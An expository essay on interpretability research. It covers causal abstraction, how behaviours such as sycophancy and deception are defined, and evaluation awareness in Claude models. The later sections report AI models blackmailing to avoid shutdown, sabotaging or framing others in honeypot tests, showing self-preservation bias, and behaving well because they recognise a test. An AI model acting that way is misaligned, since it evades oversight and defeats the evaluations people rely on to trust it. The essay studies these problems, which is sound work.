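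They also use the relation to explain what internal states represent. In the adding network, certain activations represent the sum of a and b because of what causes them and what they cause. This account allows for mistakes. Suppose the network matches the algorithm except that it treats 7 + 8 as 14. It seems natural to say that it misrepresents the sum. But an algorithm with this error built in would fit the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network makes no mistake. To call it a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly worse.

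Geiger and colleagues don't think every algorithm a network implements is a good explanation. They find it hard to see what more than implementation we could demand if we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs from one network at one time. But we usually want to predict answers to new questions, or the effects of further training, on tasks with vague boundaries. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which locating an algorithm's variables helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as the price task with a different currency.

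A harder question is how much a researcher may redescribe the system. For example, a circuit might look at two pairs of pictures and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. But the circuit might check the first pair, then work out the final answer directly from all four pictures, without checking the second pair separately. We can still define a variable for "the second pair matches" from the first check and the final answer, because "yes" means that the second pair is like the first and "no" means that it isn't. With this change of variables, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm.

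Many people would say that the network doesn't really implement the higher-level explanation. Geiger and colleagues think this objection is about whether the explanation is a good one, and they keep a permissive definition of implementation.

### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how permissive the definition is. If researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

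1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so the network loses no information about the input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

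The adding network shows roughly why this is enough. Each input produces different activations, so a sufficiently flexible map can distinguish (4, 5, 6) from other inputs, look up 4 + 5 and label the result S. Some setting of the activations makes the network output 12, and the map can send the swapped state to that setting, so the network passes the test even though the map did the addition.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. To see whether they could find one, Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible networks to act as maps. They used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm's single variable recorded the order of the names in the sentence. The algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the method can succeed even where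 the fifth assumption is false.

These maps worked on new sentences, but not on those with names that were absent from the training sentences. In a separate experiment with a small network, one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the reversible networks were too small to find the map that the theorem guarantees exists.

An obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. On Pythia, the scores of linear maps followed the model's real progress during training much more closely than those of complicated maps did. Wu and colleagues had also tested their rotations on a randomly initialised model of Alpaca's size. The best score was 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0% on their robustness checks.

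But a linear map can miss information that a network stores in a non-linear way, as some small networks do. Sutter and colleagues consider weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but note that researchers never settled the same argument about probes. They also emphasise the importance of testing maps on inputs unlike those used to train them, and recommend deciding case by case.

Linear maps can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. Swapping the property through this map then changes the output, even if the network never uses the property to control the output.

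Their most worrying example is addition in Llama-3.1-8B. If the model has a variable for carrying the one, then replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had not found such a variable. With a slightly more flexible linear map, the researchers found one that passed this test well, but when they deleted the two dimensions it used, Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this isn't conclusive. However, the researchers could also tie the carry signal to adding or subtracting amounts other than 10, even though ordinary addition doesn't use it that way.

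Researchers found a less plausible variable in Pythia-1B that also passed interchange tests, in which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural. No competent model of English uses gender this way, so passing interchange tests is necessary but not sufficient for an algorithm to be a faithful description.

### Putting a price on the description

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose that the best explanation is the shortest one that is faithful enough to the network. An explanation is faithful enough if someone who has only the explanation could reconstruct what each part of the network does, to within a tolerance that the user sets.

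They measure length in bits:

total length = wiring + parts + interpretation.

The first two terms measure how much description is needed to specify how the parts connect and what each computes. The last term measures how much is needed to relate the parts to concepts a person understands, so it depends on the person. Gauderis and colleagues call the total the compositional description length.

In one example, a classifier uses 64 input features to identify an animal and its colour, with four possible outputs. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection counts as 16.

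| Description | Wiring | Parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts that share an intermediate result | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| The same, but the colour part no longer uses the shared result | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

Splitting the block adds bits for the wiring but removes many more for the parts. Removing the unnecessary connection then cuts another 80 bits. The change would make the explanation worse if the new parts were harder to understand and took more than 80 extra bits to explain.

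This might help with the problem of complicated maps. A map that looks up the sum for every possible input should take many bits to describe, so it would score worse than a simple rotation. Gauderis and colleagues don't test this, and their example leaves out the description length of the interpretation, which is probably where those extra bits would be counted. A parasite feature is also harder to exclude by length, because the map behind it is short.

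The proposal is meant to complement causal abstraction. Interchange tests need someone to suggest an algorithm first, and compressing a network might produce candidates to test.

### Is a passed test a reduction?

The map between levels is much like one of Nagel's bridge laws. It links S, a term from the algorithm, to the network's activations, as the law for gases links temperature to molecular energy. If the accuracy is 100%, the outputs that the algorithm predicts for the tested inputs and swaps follow from the network's weights and the map. This goes beyond deriving an evaluation score, which covers only the network's behaviour without intervention. At 86%, the algorithm is an approximation, which Schaffner's version of the theory allows.

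Physicists could test their bridge law by measuring molecular energy in some other way, but researchers who use distributed alignment search train the map to make the algorithm's predictions come true. A high score on similar inputs is therefore partly a result of the training. Independent support has to come from other tests, such as trying new kinds of prompts or deleting the part that supposedly holds the variable. Alpaca's rotation did well on new prompts, but Llama's carry variable did badly in a deletion test.

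Even a perfect score wouldn't make the algorithm redundant, contrary to what Bickle's view of reduction would suggest. Without the algorithm, nobody could say why 12 is the right output after the swap, or that the swapped activations stand for a + b. Researchers also still use the algorithm to predict what the network will do. In this respect the result is closer to Nagel's view, in which temperature is still real after physicists have explained it.

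An interchange test of the deferring model would be stricter than the experiments so far. Chen and colleagues copied activations from a run without an opinion, which could show only that the model stopped deferring. An interchange test could copy them from a run in which the user backed option A on the helium question into the run in which the user backed B. If those activations encode the user's choice, and the opinion is strong enough, the model should now answer A. If it went back to answering helium, that would suggest the swap had only disrupted the opinion's effect. To derive the deference rate as well, researchers would need to find u and Δ in the network and show that swapping either one changes the model's answers as the rule predicts.

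## What counts as one behaviour?

An interchange test can show that a network uses a certain rule when it defers, but only after someone decides which answers count as deferring. This decision affects which level of explanation fits. For example, if giving in to a bare "Are you sure?" counts as deferring, the explanation has to cover more than Llama's opinion heads.

Philosophers call this individuating a behaviour, which means giving a rule that decides which outputs are instances of it.

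### Four definitions of deferring

Suppose a user writes, "I think 18 − 12 is 5. Am I right?" and a model answers "Yes".

The narrowest definition of the behaviour is that the model outputs the token "Yes" on this one prompt. Researchers can establish this by running the prompt once, or many times if the model picks its words partly at random. The matching explanation is just as narrow, and could be a list of activations or, more helpfully, an attribution graph like the one that traces "Austin" back to Dallas and Texas. But this definition doesn't imply that the model gave in to anyone, because it might have said "Yes" because it begins most of its replies that way or is bad at subtraction.

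A second definition is agreement with false claims on one test set. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built such a test from simple arithmetic and factual questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, which rules out bad subtraction as the reason for agreeing with a false claim. Let y be the model's answer, c the user's claim and y* the right answer. When y = c, the agreement is sycophantic if c ≠ y* and genuine if c = y*.

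In both cases the model repeats what the user said, so a definition based only on the form of the reply would count them as one behaviour. The researchers found a direction for each kind of agreement in the activations of their main model, Qwen3-30B. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was about 0.99 in the early layers, which seem to represent only that the model is agreeing, and fell to 0.07 by layer 25.

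To show that a model has the behaviour under the second definition, evaluators need its rate of agreement on a sample of prompts and its answers to the plain questions. A circuit is a natural level of explanation here because the prompts are similar enough that the model could use the same components for most of them.

The third definition is agreement across tasks and wordings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews several tests that isolate different forms of sycophancy. SYCON Bench measures how soon a model changes its position when a user keeps pressing. ELEPHANT measures how much a model flatters the image users want to have of themselves. Some of the researchers who built ELEPHANT also studied advice about personal conflicts, and found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

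A model could score badly on all of these tests for unrelated reasons. To show that the tests measure one behaviour, researchers would want to see the scores rise and fall together, and an intervention designed on one test work on the others. Vennemeyer and colleagues tried their steering method on SYCON Bench, and it again changed sycophantic agreement without affecting praise. However, they derived the steering directions from that benchmark's responses, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism there as on the arithmetic questions. If the tests do measure one behaviour, the explanation probably has to be a representation or an algorithm that the tasks share. Without one, only a disposition of the whole model will explain the results on all of them.

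Finally, we could define the behaviour as deference in order to please. Some writers include this motive in their definition of "sycophancy" and others don't. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) draws on definitions of both kinds. One from 2021 describes sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, while one from 2022 mentions only that models repeat back the answers users prefer.

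Testing for a motive requires changing what would please the user and seeing whether the answer changes too. Shapira and colleagues therefore told models that only a private grader would see their answers, but this made little difference to the answers. They also checked that the models understood this instruction and used it when it was relevant, since a model that ignored it would have produced the same result. In another test, the user and an apparently reliable source backed different wrong answers. When models changed their answer, they mostly sided with the source.

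On this definition, Sonnet 5 might defer very little, even though it switched to the user's answer 78% of the time. That depends on what "in order to" means. Training may have rewarded agreement because it pleased human raters, and left the model with a habit of agreeing even when there is nobody to please. The private grader tests for a present aim, so it would miss a habit with that history. A present aim is a goal of the whole model, so the whole model is the right level at which to describe it. A circuit could support the claim that the model has this goal, but only if part of the circuit represented the user's approval and affected the answer accordingly.

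### Outputs, moves and patterns of action

Other researchers have tried to say what a language model's behaviour is in general. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, define a behaviour as a function from inputs to features of the output:

B: X → F,

where X is the set of possible inputs and F a set of features, such as whether the text will get stuck repeating itself. A behaviour in this sense is a rule that predicts one aspect of what the model will do. They measure how much the rule explains by the number of bits of information it gives about the output. If a model defers on half of its prompts and a rule predicts exactly which half, the rule gives one bit per prompt.

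If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the most informative rule is a copy of the model, which explains nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore also want the rule to be short. They look for the behaviour that minimises

(length of the rule) + α × (uncertainty about the output that remains once we know the rule's prediction),

where α determines how much the second term counts.

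Suppose a model defers on half of 400 prompts, and we want to describe only whether it defers on each one. Listing the outcomes takes 400 bits and leaves no uncertainty. A general rule takes 50 bits but is wrong 8% of the time, equally often in both directions, which leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty per prompt. The rule's total is therefore 50 + 400 × 0.4, or about 210 bits, compared with 400 for the list. With only 50 prompts, the list would take 50 bits and the rule about 70. Treating every prompt as its own behaviour makes sense only when there are very few prompts.

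Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think of language models as taking part in conversations, and of their behaviour as the moves they make, such as asserting something, raising a question, challenging the user or calling a tool. On this view, "Yes" isn't a behaviour by itself, because it can be part of different moves. "Yes, it's 5" concedes the point, but "Yes, I see how you got that, but it's 6" doesn't. A model can also concede without saying "Yes".

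This makes evaluation harder because someone has to judge what each reply is doing. But it is closer to what most people mean by giving in, and it provides a principled way to group different wordings under the third definition.

Friedman and Duede agree with Holtzman and colleagues that counting a new behaviour for each prompt would usually give too many. They leave the question partly open, though, because a small change to a prompt can meaningfully change the conversation, and some research needs to separate such prompts. For example, "I think it's B" and "My doctor thinks it's B" differ by only a few words, and a general test of deference might reasonably count the responses to them as one behaviour. A study of medical advice probably shouldn't, because the doctor's opinion gives the model more reason to reconsider.

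Agents that take many steps raise a further problem, because different processes can lead to the same outcome, which behavioural scientists call equifinality. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) define behaviour as the patterns of action that arise when an agent interacts with its environment. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Likewise, one coding agent might fix a bug while another hard-codes answers for the failing cases, and both would pass the tests.

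Cherep and colleagues state the problem formally. Let M be the score and φ some property we care about, such as an agent's strategy. If two agents A and B have M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B), the score doesn't identify the property. They cite a 2021 case in which researchers limited a robot controller to switching fully on or fully off. It scored the same as ordinary controllers in simulation, but could damage a physical robot.

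Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer and two agents both give it. One adopts it immediately, while the other searches the web first and finds a page with the same mistake. An evaluation that records only the final answer counts both as deferring to the user. If behaviour is a pattern of action, the two agents behaved differently, and a circuit that explains the first agent's answer may explain little about the second's. An explanation of the second answer also has to include the web page.

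The boundaries between patterns of action are often debatable. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026), an automatic system labelled what was happening in recordings of computer use. Many of its apparent mistakes about procedures were differences over where to divide them. For example, it treated a sequence as one search when it could reasonably be counted as several. Its labels for procedures were wrong about as often when its label at the level below was right (37.3%) as when that label was wrong (36.2%), so getting the small steps right did not help settle where a procedure began or ended.

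Researchers sometimes choose a grain for purely practical reasons. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes a method for finding differences between language models at roughly the level of words. It uses this level because tokens are hard for people to interpret and vary between models, and phrases and sentences can be hard to pick out in some kinds of document.

### Defining a behaviour by its cause

Researchers can also define a behaviour by what produces it. They have defined induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen, both by mechanism and by behaviour. In 2021, researchers described how these heads use information from an earlier head to find what followed the current token last time and copy it. The following year, researchers instead counted any head that scored highly on a test with repeated random sequences. The two definitions don't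 pick out exactly the same heads, because some high-scoring heads also do other things. Someone who finds high-scoring heads in a large model might therefore overestimate how well they understand its internal workings.

Defining a behaviour by its cause can automatically make it reducible to that cause. Suppose a model agrees with false claims on 60% of prompts, and its opinion heads cause the agreement on 50% of prompts while other mechanisms cause it on the remaining 10%. If deferring means agreeing with a false claim, the heads explain five-sixths of it. If deferring means agreeing because of the opinion heads, they explain all of it, and no experiment could have shown otherwise. The facts about the model are the same under both definitions, but the second replaces the question of what causes deference with the question of how much of the agreement is deference.

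This resembles a bridge law that is true by convention, a kind Nagel allowed for. It is legitimate as long as researchers don't present the 100% as a discovery.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies behaviours by first finding groups of neurons inside a model. At one setting, the method found 5,281 groups that each explained at least ten prompts held back for testing, and a language model then described what each group did. Some of the behaviours were very narrow, such as completing the phrase "each other", or choosing between "of", "for" and "to" after the word "demand". It is unsurprising that each behaviour depends on a small group of neurons, because the researchers found the behaviours by looking for such groups. The held-back prompts are still a useful test, because a group that explained only the examples used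 to find it would have failed.

Definitions that classify a behaviour by its cause don't always name particular parts of the model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. An intention is an internal cause, but the definition doesn't specify which attention heads or features, if any, amount to an intention. Researchers would still have to discover that, so reducing deception to those parts wouldn't be true by definition.

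Because it is controversial whether models have intentions, we could define deception by behaviour alone and say that a model deceives if it keeps giving misleading answers where users will predictably misunderstand them. Evaluators could test for this without examining the model's internals. But Williams and colleagues point out that people who hope to detect deception from those internals need a richer definition that includes intentions, because the weaker one would leave nothing further inside the model to detect.

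Definitions by output still work when researchers are wrong about the cause. If chemists had defined fire as the release of phlogiston, they would have had to conclude that fire did not exist once they rejected phlogiston. Output definitions also carry over to new kinds of model. Holtzman and colleagues imagine a "Newformer", a model that outperforms transformers but has no attention. We could still ask whether it repeats itself or gives in to users. If we had defined giving in by the activity of certain attention heads, a Newformer could not count as giving in, even if it often agreed with users that 18 − 12 is 5.

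However, defining a behaviour by its cause usually leads to better predictions, provided the cause is correctly identified. Someone who knows how an attention head copies text can predict what will happen on unusual inputs or after an intervention much better than someone who has only the test scores.

### What a coarser grouping costs

Output definitions still leave a choice about how broadly to group the outputs. Suppose researchers use a description of a circuit to predict what a model will do on 100 prompts where the user is wrong. These figures are invented:

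| | Model keeps its answer | Model takes the user's answer | Model picks a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit description implies "keeps" | 38 | 4 | 2 |
| Circuit description implies "takes the user's" | 3 | 40 | 8 |
| Circuit description implies "picks a third" | 0 | 2 | 3 |

With three classes, the description doesn't match the model's behaviour on 19 prompts. If the researchers merge the last two classes into "changes its answer", the 10 mismatches between those classes disappear, leaving 9. If they merge all three into "gives an answer", no mismatches remain.

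Merging classes can never increase the disagreement between the description and the model. Let c_i be the class the description implies for prompt i, m_i the class of the model's actual answer, and g the function that assigns each class to a broader one. If c_i = m_i, then g(c_i) = g(m_i), so the description and the model still agree on every prompt they agreed on before. The amount of disagreement also limits how wrong a rate derived from the description can be, so the limit for coarser behaviours is at least as tight.

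But the guarantee becomes less informative as the number of classes falls. Someone with no description of the circuit could always guess the model's most common class. With three classes, this guess is "takes the user's answer", which is wrong 54 times, and the circuit description gets 35 more prompts right. With two, the guess is "changes its answer", which is wrong 41 times, and the description gets 32 more right. With one class, the guess is always right, so the description can't improve on it.

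Merging also brings in more mechanisms. On 13 of the prompts, the model picked an answer that neither it nor the user had suggested before. Perhaps the extra text in the prompt disrupted the model's processing, and the opinion heads weren't involved. If these prompts count as the same behaviour as the rest, an explanation has to include whatever caused these answers. Researchers could list both mechanisms. Or, since the proportional description changes with the effect, they could move up a level and say that added text makes the model's answers less stable. That description covers every case in the class but no longer predicts which answer the model will switch to.

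This problem is severe for the third definition of deferring. A score that combines arithmetic, personal advice and long arguments might be easy to predict roughly, even if any single mechanism explains very little of it.

### When to split a label

Scientists can revise their account of which behaviour needs explaining as they learn about the mechanisms behind it. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson call this "reconstituting the phenomena". In 1953, surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobes of Henry Molaison (H. M.), a man with severe epilepsy. He could no longer form conscious memories of new facts and events, but he could still learn skills, such as tracing a star that he saw only in a mirror. Researchers concluded from his case and from animal studies that the two kinds of memory, declarative and procedural, have different mechanisms. On this reasoning, "memory" had been used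 as one name for two things. Craver examines the argument in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* and treats similar arguments as central to the neuroscience of memory.

A single patient isn't conclusive evidence, since learning to trace a star might be easier and so survive more damage. A double dissociation, in which each ability can fail while the other survives, is better evidence.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) borrowed this idea in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They compared factual sycophancy, where a model corrects a false claim and then accepts it, with opinion sycophancy, where it starts neutral and then adopts the user's view. They trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the other. A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a random sycophantic response higher than a random non-sycophantic one, and guessing gives 0.5.

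In Google's Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual sycophancy had an AUC of 0.98 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of probe had an AUC of 0.91 on factual sycophancy but only 0.61 on opinion sycophancy, not much better than guessing. The steering directions for the two kinds were also similar in Gemma, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, but not in Llama, where it was −0.11.

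Splitting the label also made steering more effective. With a single steering direction for both kinds, the researchers could reduce opinion sycophancy in Llama to 14% before too many responses became unclassifiable. With a separate direction for each, they reduced it to 7%. Factual sycophancy improved less, from 11% to 9%. The researchers note that small differences between the two sets of conversations may account for some of the separation.

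Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement and praise can also be changed separately. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the most affected of the other behaviours changed by 1.0 point. A developer who trained this model to stop flattering people might find that it still agreed with just as many false claims.

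Other researchers had still managed to steer "sycophancy" as a whole, and Vennemeyer and colleagues think this worked because a direction derived from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each separate behaviour. Suppose praise lies along (1, 0) and agreement along (0, 1). If half of the examples show each behaviour, the average direction is (½, ½), and pushing the activations along it increases both. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a label covers only one mechanism.

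### When to keep it

If researchers split a label every time they found two mechanisms, no behaviour could have more than one mechanism. Multiple realisation would be impossible by definition, so there would be no question of whether it blocks reduction. We would also have to say that the Clock and Pizza networks don't both do modular addition, although they give the same answers to the same sums.

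How a behaviour splits by mechanism also depends on the model. Going by the results of Baez and colleagues, factual and opinion sycophancy would be two behaviours in Llama but one in Gemma. An evaluator comparing the two models would then have no common list of behaviours. Keeping "agrees with the user too readily" as one behaviour avoids this problem, but the explanation then leaves out how each model does it.

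It is also not always clear whether two mechanisms are different. Craver argued in 2009 that convention partly determines whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. If he is right, we can't decide how to group behaviours just by discovering the parts of their mechanisms. For example, sycophantic and genuine agreement are nearly identical in Qwen's early layers and distinct in its later ones, so whether they share a mechanism depends on which layers we count.

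The evidence on deception is similarly mixed. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), earlier work found that different types of deception can have different representations, though some overlap heavily. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes designed for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery. Only 8 of the probes ranked among the three best for their own type, and several types were easy for many of the probes to detect. The paper suggests that the probes were partly detecting a shared signal of deceptive intent.

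*Rift* (2026) goes further and reports a largely shared pattern for deception across models and languages. A probe trained on lies told in role play also worked on a game where the prompt asked the model to make the user believe something false. But both situations seem to involve falsehoods that the prompt called for, so they may be more like each other than like a model misleading someone unprompted. Relying on probes for either conclusion is also a problem, because the study of spontaneous and instructed deception found that what detects deception can differ from what controls it.

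If the shared signal affects what models say, it would be reasonable to keep treating deception as one behaviour and explain it at the level of that signal, even if fabrication and omission use different circuits further on. If the signal only makes deception detectable, there is a stronger case for treating fabrication and omission as separate behaviours.

Researchers may even want to treat two behaviours with different names as one. Shapira and colleagues propose treating factual sycophancy as part of in-context updating, the general process of revising answers in response to new information. Opus 5, which rarely switched to a user's answer, also accepted only 27% of suggestions from more credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The rates of switching to a user's answer and accepting credible suggestions also fell together when the researchers applied remedies for sycophancy to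 a single model, with correlations of about 0.9. This suggests that the link is not just due to Opus 5 being less likely to change its answers.

Merging the two definitions of sycophancy changes which answers count as errors. Vennemeyer and colleagues call a model sycophantic when it adopts a user's claim that is false. Shapira and colleagues instead judge the model's change of answer by the support available at the time. A user who cites apparently good evidence for a wrong answer may give the model a good reason to change its mind. They define the failure as giving the user's word more weight than it deserves, which a model can do even when an unsupported claim happens to be true.

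A label's purpose can also be a reason to split it, even when the mechanism gives no reason to. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that a model can write malware, another keeps the home addresses of public figures private, and a third responds to a description of chest pain by sending the user to emergency care without offering a diagnosis. A method that looked only for concealed information might flag all three as deception. Developers should remove the first and keep the other two, so they would need separate labels even if all three circuits worked in exactly the same way.

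## When does a behavioural evaluation need evidence from inside the model?

A model that hid dangerous abilities only from regulators would do well on the regulators' tests, so the score couldn't reveal that it was hiding them. A good score can also mislead when the model isn't hiding anything.

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it tested the model on about 52,000 prompts in which the model could gain something by doing harm. In one scenario, the model is an assistant at a fictional company and learns that it could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive. In others, it can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime. Earlier Claude models, and several from other companies, had consistently acted unethically in such settings, but the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on the new model, lists only two deceptive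 actions.

The simplest explanation for the score is that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well. But it also raised the possibility that it was being tested much more often than earlier models had, so perhaps it behaved well because it recognised the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Both explanations fit the score, but they lead to different predictions about what the model would do in a real company, where nothing looks like a test.

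### How often the model mentioned a test

Anthropic also used an automated auditor, an AI system that invents scenarios and plays the other people in them. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because the situation looked like a test or a trick. For instance, when a simulated user kept announcing a strong political opinion and then abruptly switching sides, the model replied that people don't change their minds like that and that the user was probably testing it.

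Two outside organisations also found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more often than earlier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that an early version mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. The nonprofit Apollo Research found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some of Apollo's tests, the model was more likely to be honest when its written reasoning included the suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo couldn't rule out that this suspicion partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

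The institute also asked the models directly whether a situation was a test or real use, and Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. It seems more likely than they were to bring up the subject, but no better at telling the difference. If so, earlier models may also have recognised many tests without saying so.

One remedy is to throw out every run in which the model mentions a test and look at the rest. On a set of 100 prompts that Anthropic studied more closely, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. That leaves fewer than 20 runs. A model that misbehaved 10% of the time would have about a one in eight chance of not misbehaving in 20 runs (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so the absence of misbehaviour in so few runs is weak evidence. And if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, sorting the runs by what it writes won't separate the two explanations.

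### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Sonnet 4.5 and used it to compare an early version from the last stage of training with the finished model. On the tests for misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had grown most. For one set of tests, the researchers measured the features only while the model was reading the prompt, so the activity couldn't have been a response to the model's own remarks about tests.

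A second method exaggerates the difference between two models. If z_new and z_old are the scores that the new and old models give to each possible next token, the researchers sample from

z_new + α(z_new − z_old).

The method adds α times the difference between the new and old models' word scores to the new model's scores. Setting α = 0 leaves the new model unchanged, and α = 1 doubles its difference from the old one, so a word that scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one would score 3. When the researchers amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 in this way, the resulting model mentioned tests more often and earlier. In one scenario it identified a test that the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned, which suggests that the ordinary model had some recognition of the test, but too weak to appear in its output.

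Neither method shows that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. To test for this effect, the researchers returned to the 100 prompts, which they call synthetic honeypots because each is an AI-written scenario that tempts the model to do something wrong. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent or support test recognition. Ten were features from the autoencoder. They made each of the other four by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then reran the honeypots while steering the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

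Suppressing any of the 14 features made the model mention tests significantly less. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually on 1–5% of prompts and at most on 8–9%, while suppressing others caused no misbehaviour. As a control, suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misbehaviour. Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts.

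Anthropic concludes that test recognition accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models on certain tests. How much it accounts for depends heavily on which direction is suppressed. Sonnet 4.5 had improved on Sonnet 4 by 11 points. Suppressing the most damaging direction shrinks the improvement to 2 or 3 points, which could be chance with only 100 prompts. Suppressing the directions that led to 1–5% misbehaviour leaves 6 to 10 points. Only Sonnet 4.5 was steered, though, and Anthropic expects other Claude models to be sensitive to test recognition too, so Sonnet 4 might have misbehaved more than 11% of the time under the same steering.

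The researchers also acknowledge that they set the steering strength by trial and error, since too little has no effect and too much makes the model incoherent, and that they excluded nonsensical responses. They add that the honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training.

The random features rule out the explanation that a strong enough push in any direction makes a model misbehave. They don't show that the 14 directions represent only tests. The feature for fake or suspicious content, for example, also makes the model more likely to write "fraud". Suppressing it might make the model less suspicious in general, and so slower to notice that it is helping with a crime, whether or not it thinks the crime is real. Researchers could check this by suppressing the same direction on harmful requests that the model has no reason to take for a test. If the model became just as willing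 to help with those, the effect wouldn't depend on recognising tests.

Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive anyone, though it warns that its search was far from conclusive. When steering made the model behave worse, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing aims of its own. The researchers suspect that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. Some internal evidence also supports the more flattering explanation of the score. Two features, one for sinister, mystical-sounding AI characters and one for prompts that describe misaligned AIs, had become less active over training.

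### Other models, other results

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 two months later. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, steering again made the model mention tests less, but this time it had little effect on misconduct. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling honeypots. Hua guesses, without much confidence, that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to do the right thing.

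Hua would have liked Anthropic to steer until the model stopped mentioning tests. A reply to his post points out that this might not help, because steering could make the model less willing to talk about tests, or to say anything controversial, without stopping it from recognising them. A null result for Opus 4.5 could then mean either that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests, or that steering didn't stop it from recognising them.

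*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check on a test of whether models favour their own survival. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, removing the direction for test recognition barely changed the score. Steering the model towards recognition cut the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of responses containing words that suggest awareness of a test from 0.8% to 5.2%. The paper takes the first result as evidence that hidden recognition wasn't making the models look better than they are. That is reasonable, but removing the direction would also have little effect if the model hardly recognised the test to begin with. Given the second result, the score would probably become less trustworthy if a later version of the model recognised tests more often.

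Claude Mythos Preview is a much more capable model from April 2026. According to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing directions for testing and monitoring made the model more cooperative with human misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. If that summary is right, even "behaves well because it recognises a test" may be too coarse a description, since recognising a test seems to matter for some kinds of misconduct and much less for others.

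Steering may also be a weak way to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model built so that researchers can observe when it recognises a test without saying so. The model writes a certain marker more often when it seems to be in an evaluation. Adding a line to its prompt saying this was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset. A line saying the model was in deployment did much less, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering the activations worked less well than changing the prompt. So if steering doesn't change a commercial model's behaviour, the model may still recognise the test.

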